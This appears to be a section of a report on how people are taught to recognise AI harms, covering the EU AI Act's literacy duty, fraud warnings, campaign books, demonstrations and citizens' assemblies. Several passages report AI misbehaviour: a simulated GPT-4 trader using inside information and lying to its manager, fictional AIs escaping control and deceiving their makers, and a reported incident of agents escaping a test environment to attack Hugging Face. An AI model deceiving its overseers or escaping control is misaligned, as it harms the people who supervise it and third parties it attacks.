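Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act originally required organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Commission proposed dropping this direct duty in November 2025, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping a weaker one, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Since July 2026, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches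 a particular level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the change on the grounds that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular.

The Act's definition of AI literacy is close to the first part of threat awareness. It includes awareness of AI's risks and the "possible harm it can cause", and it covers "affected persons" as well as the organisations that make and use AI. The duty to train people is much narrower. According to the text reproduced in Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, it applies only to staff and others who operate AI on the organisation's behalf. A bank has to support the training of a clerk who uses AI to assess loans, but not of a customer whose application the AI rejects.

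The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, suggests that training first cover general opportunities and risks, perhaps through role play, and later the risks of the particular systems a firm uses. It also advises firms to keep records of their training. The law prescribes no course, test or certificate, so a firm can comply without finding out what its employees learned. MinnaLearn now sells companies a course that takes under an hour and advertises it on the Elements of AI site as "the required training for capable, safe AI adoption". If the course focuses on checking procedures, an hour is about enough to teach one or two.

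### What goes with knowing more about AI

People who know less about AI are generally keener to use it, according to seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). Most people expect the opposite, and all 36 executives at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

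In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI, then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower on average, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. About 42% of the students failed an attention check, but excluding them didn't change the statistical significance of the result.

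Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to a sense of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot works may be awed when it judges whether a joke is funny, while someone who knows about training data and pattern matching is less impressed. In a later study of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI were more willing to leave it tasks that seemed to need human qualities such as humour or emotion. The reverse was true for tasks that seemed to need only things like logic.

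A study of 1,000 people in the same series is the most relevant to threat awareness. Those who knew less about AI were more afraid of what it might do to humanity and thought it less capable, yet they were still slightly more interested in using it. When the researchers held fear and perceived capability constant, the link between low knowledge and interest became stronger, which suggests that one or both had slightly reduced people's interest. Even so, a person can fear AI in general and still use a chatbot for homework or tell it about their private troubles.

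This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that people who knew more about ChatGPT tended to see greater risks in it. Both could be right if people who learn how AI works stop fearing a robot uprising and start worrying about invented facts and leaked data.

Tully and colleagues measured what people knew but didn't teach them anything, so the studies can't show what a course would do. People who already distrust AI may simply read more about it. The tests covered where AI is used, how it works and what rules apply, and someone could know all of this without being able to recognise a harm. The comparison of 27 countries is the weakest part, because its measure of literacy counted things like AI job titles and online programming activity, which reflect a country's software industry more than what its public knows.

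If teaching did have the same effect, a course that made AI less mysterious would reduce both fear and enthusiasm. That would suit the Finnish aim of making people feel less threatened, but governments that supported the course for competitive advantage, as Aschemann says some did, would welcome it less.

### Official warnings

In March 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, advised people on calls that might use a clone of a relative's voice. It told them to ring the relative back on a number they knew, and to try other relatives or friends if nobody answered. The second step helps when the caller claims to have lost their phone. The FTC also described a demand for payment by wire transfer, cryptocurrency or gift card, which are hard to trace or recover, as a sign of a scam, however real the voice sounds.

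The FBI's December 2024 announcement covers more kinds of AI fraud and recommends both procedures to follow and flaws to look for. The procedures include agreeing on a secret word with family members, and hanging up and ringing the organisation that the caller claims to represent. The announcement also advises people to look for distorted hands, unrealistic teeth and odd shadows, and to listen closely to a caller's tone and choice of words. Participants in an experiment by Barrington and colleagues did badly at much the same listening task in quiet conditions. In May 2025, after criminals had used AI-made voice messages to impersonate senior American officials, the FBI acknowledged that such content was often difficult to identify.

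In Britain, the Home Office's Stop! Think Fraud campaign gives general advice on scams, and customers of most large banks can dial 159 to reach their bank. A single number is easier to remember than a procedure, though it only helps with calls that claim to come from a bank. Starling Bank promoted family "safe phrases" in September 2024 and published a survey of about 3,000 British adults alongside the campaign. It found that 46% hadn't known voice-cloning scams existed, so we can't assume the public has even the first level of awareness of the simplest AI harm. The survey also found that 28% believed such a scam had targeted them in the past year, but this figure is hard to trust because people who can't tell a cloned voice from a real one don't know how many such calls they have received.

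None of these organisations seems to have published a test of whether people who saw the advice were less likely to lose money. Fraud statistics don't show whether the advice worked. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, but that figure covers every kind of fraud, and losses might have risen faster without the warnings.

Governments offer households much less guidance on other AI harms. The UK's National Risk Register of 2023 treated AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency. The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, covers loss of control and biological misuse in detail. Both are mainly for officials and other professionals. Australia's eSafety Commissioner came closer to public advice in February 2025 by warning that children can become dependent on companion chatbots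 and withdraw from other people. Parents could watch for withdrawal, although many teenagers withdraw for other reasons.

### Books, films and advice to tell a friend

Campaigners concentrate on the catastrophic harms that official advice leaves out. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Soares presented at Harvard, reached the New York Times bestseller list. It includes a story about a fictional AI called Sable, which escapes its developer's control and eventually releases an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that real events would probably unfold differently, and argue that the ending is easier to predict than the path. That position is coherent, but it makes the story a poor guide to what to watch for. The main action the book offers readers is to press governments for an international halt.

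*AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, gives outsiders more to watch for. It describes month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and loses control of its systems. The public learns of the danger when a whistleblower leaks an internal memo to the New York Times. The story then splits into two endings, and in one of them AI kills nearly everyone. A leaked memo about a system that deceives its makers is a plausible sign of loss of control, and ordinary newspaper readers could see it.

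This much detail can make the story seem likelier than it is, as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman studied. The date in the title is also a problem because people may treat an uneventful 2027 as proof that the warning was wrong, although the scenario presented the year as one possibility among several. Vice-President JD Vance said in 2025 that he had read the scenario, so it reached at least one person with the power to act.

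Films and videos reach larger audiences. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. An online video retelling *AI 2027* has had millions of views. In 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare the value for money of YouTube channels about AI safety. They adjusted the minutes people spent watching for the kind of audience and the quality of the message. Watch time is a better measure than views, some of which last only a few seconds, but the adjustments were their own judgements, and nobody asked the viewers what they had learned.

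In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety started three initiatives within about a week to mobilise online creators and the music industry, according to *Center for AI Safety Launches Three Creator Initiatives to Mobilize Public Voices* (2026). They are too new to have had a measurable effect. Recruiting creators makes sense if people listen more to someone they already follow than to a research organisation, but a musician's fans may learn little beyond how the musician feels about AI.

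80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, recommends that ordinary people raise awareness of AI risks by telling friends, family and colleagues candidly about their concerns, sending them videos, posting on social media and contacting elected representatives. It argues that large majorities already think AI is advancing dangerously fast but don't yet consider the issue extremely important. This fits The Argument's poll, in which few voters ranked AI among their top two issues.

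The advice from 80,000 Hours does better than most warnings at giving people something they can do. The organization suggests picking one action and starting that week, and it tells people who write to a politician to use their own words, make one specific request and ask for a reply. It cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff said that a visit or a personal email would help sway an undecided member. Staff may overstate how much their own office listens, and there seems to be no evaluation of the advice itself.

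It also tells people whose main fear is extinction or bioweapons to say so directly, so that politicians don't lump that fear in with broader concerns about AI. Trippenbach and colleagues would rather start with harms such as those to jobs and children. The two approaches may suit different audiences, since a constituent explaining a sincere fear to a politician has a different task from an organisation choosing a slogan.

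People who pass on what they have read also pass on its errors. 80,000 Hours suggests telling politicians that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages but that only about 700 had joined the attack on the company, Hugging Face. Seven hundred is alarming enough, and if a letter to a politician gives the higher figure, an adviser who checks it may trust the rest of the letter less.

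### Whether warnings help to sell AI

Some critics think frightening stories about AI serve the companies that make it. The historian Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a technology's sales pitch but treats it as a reason for fear instead of hope. In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna group people who predict doom with people who predict paradise, since both assume AI will be enormously powerful.

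Some warnings about AI have also served as publicity. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, because of worries about misuse, and got far more press coverage than a language model usually did at the time. The caution may have been sincere, but it also made the model seem formidable. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

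Work by Tully and colleagues suggests how warnings about AI could attract customers. If people are keener to use AI when it seems magical, a campaign that portrays it as almost all-powerful might make a chatbot more attractive to someone who doesn't know how it works. The campaign would also frighten people, and fear may make them less willing to use AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether showing people a warning about extinction makes them more or less willing to use or pay for AI.

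The criticism fits company executives much better than it fits Soares and Yudkowsky, who want governments to stop anyone from building more powerful systems. Calling for such a ban is unlikely to help OpenAI sell subscriptions. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it. The agents did attack Hugging Face, and anyone who dismissed the news as marketing would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the danger.

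Another complaint is that this work persuades rather than educates, and campaigners could hardly deny it. 80,000 Hours openly wants to change what the public treats as a priority. That is fine if the claims are true and the purpose is plain. But campaigners who count only signatures or views won't find out whether they have taught anyone to recognize a sign of trouble.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration can show every step of a harm in a few minutes. For the American programme *60 Minutes* in May 2023, the security expert Rachel Tobac cloned the voice of the presenter Sharyn Alfonsi and rang one of Alfonsi's colleagues, whose phone displayed Alfonsi's name. The colleague read out Alfonsi's passport number. Viewers could see that the voice and caller ID were both fake, and that the request for private information was the warning sign. The same month, Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a hearing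 on AI by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and spoken by a clone of his voice, which he revealed only after it had played.

Demonstrations of AI agents are harder to follow. In November 2023, at the UK's AI Safety Summit, the research group Apollo Research showed a version of GPT-4 acting as a stock trader in a simulation. The model received a tip about a secret merger, traded on it despite having been told this was illegal, and then denied to its manager that it had used inside information. But an audience can grasp this one easily because human traders have done the same. Sceptics can fairly object that the researchers designed the simulation to put the model under pressure, so it shows that such behaviour is possible, not that it is common.

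Research on advertising suggests that people learn more from being fooled themselves than from hearing that others get fooled. In experiments published in 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues taught students to recognise adverts that used fake experts. Telling students they were vulnerable did little. The lesson worked much better when the researchers first showed them that they had just fallen for such an advert.

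The phishing exercises at UC San Diego Health also showed people their own mistakes and achieved very little, but staff there could close the training page, whereas the students were in a study and had to pay attention. A live audience is more like the students. A presenter could clone a volunteer's voice on stage, with permission, and then have everyone practise ringing back. No published trial seems to have tested whether people who attend such an event cope better with a fake call later.

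### Citizens' assemblies

In a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group hears from experts, discusses an issue for several days and makes recommendations. Belgium held one on AI in early 2024, with 60 people meeting over three weekends. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran a panel of 11 people around the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

Few people can get this much time with experts. The Belgian panel included roughly one resident in 200,000, so an assembly can build public awareness only if other people hear its conclusions. Organisers design assemblies to produce recommendations for governments, and rarely test whether members get better at recognising harms.

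The most carefully measured exercise is probably the Community Forum that Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with Meta in October 2023. In it, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met online to discuss how chatbots should behave. The organisers surveyed participants before and afterwards and used a control group. The forum concentrated on people's opinions of chatbots and the rules for them, and Meta had an interest in the subject because it makes a chatbot. Deliberation has taught people facts about other issues. About 300 British adults who spent a weekend discussing crime in 1994 answered more factual questions correctly afterwards than before.

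Oregon has found a way to share that learning. A panel of about 20 citizens studies a ballot measure and writes a one-page statement, which the state has mailed to every voter in the official pamphlet. John Gastil and colleagues found in experiments that reading the statement improved voters' knowledge of the measure, even when the facts didn't suit their politics. An assembly on AI could write a similar page on, for example, what evidence would suggest that a developer is losing control of its systems. Readers might trust such a page more than one from a company or a campaign group.

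### Cues, actions and evidence compared

| Type | Harm covered | Cue taught | Action offered | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI | Fabricated evidence and other social effects, mostly in one section | Little beyond the fact that fakes exist | Learn more about AI | Enrolments and certificates |
| School framework | Misinformation, privacy, bias and others, spread across subjects | Depends on the lesson | Question and check AI's output | None yet; PISA 2029 will test pupils |
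| Training under Article 4 | Risks of the AI an employer uses | Depends on the employer | Use the system carefully | None required by law |
| FTC and FBI warnings | Cloned voices and other AI fraud | Urgent demands for money, unusual ways of paying; for the FBI, also visible flaws | Ring back; agree on a secret word | No published test of the advice |
| Books, scenarios and films | Loss of control and extinction | Usually none; a leaked memo in *AI 2027* | Mostly political | Audience figures; small rises in perceived risk after talks and videos |
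| 80,000 Hours' advice | Catastrophic risks from AI | None | Tell friends; contact representatives | Staff opinions about letters and visits |
| Demonstrations | Fraud, or an agent that deceives | A request for private information; an agent's hidden reasoning | Ring back, for fraud | None for AI; mixed results from adverts and phishing |
| Citizens' assemblies | Whatever the organisers choose | Rarely any | Recommend policies | Changes in opinion; gains in knowledge on other subjects |

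None of these courses, warnings or campaigns gives people a sign to look for on their own screens that would reveal an intrusion by an AI agent, the harm that made the most news in 2026.
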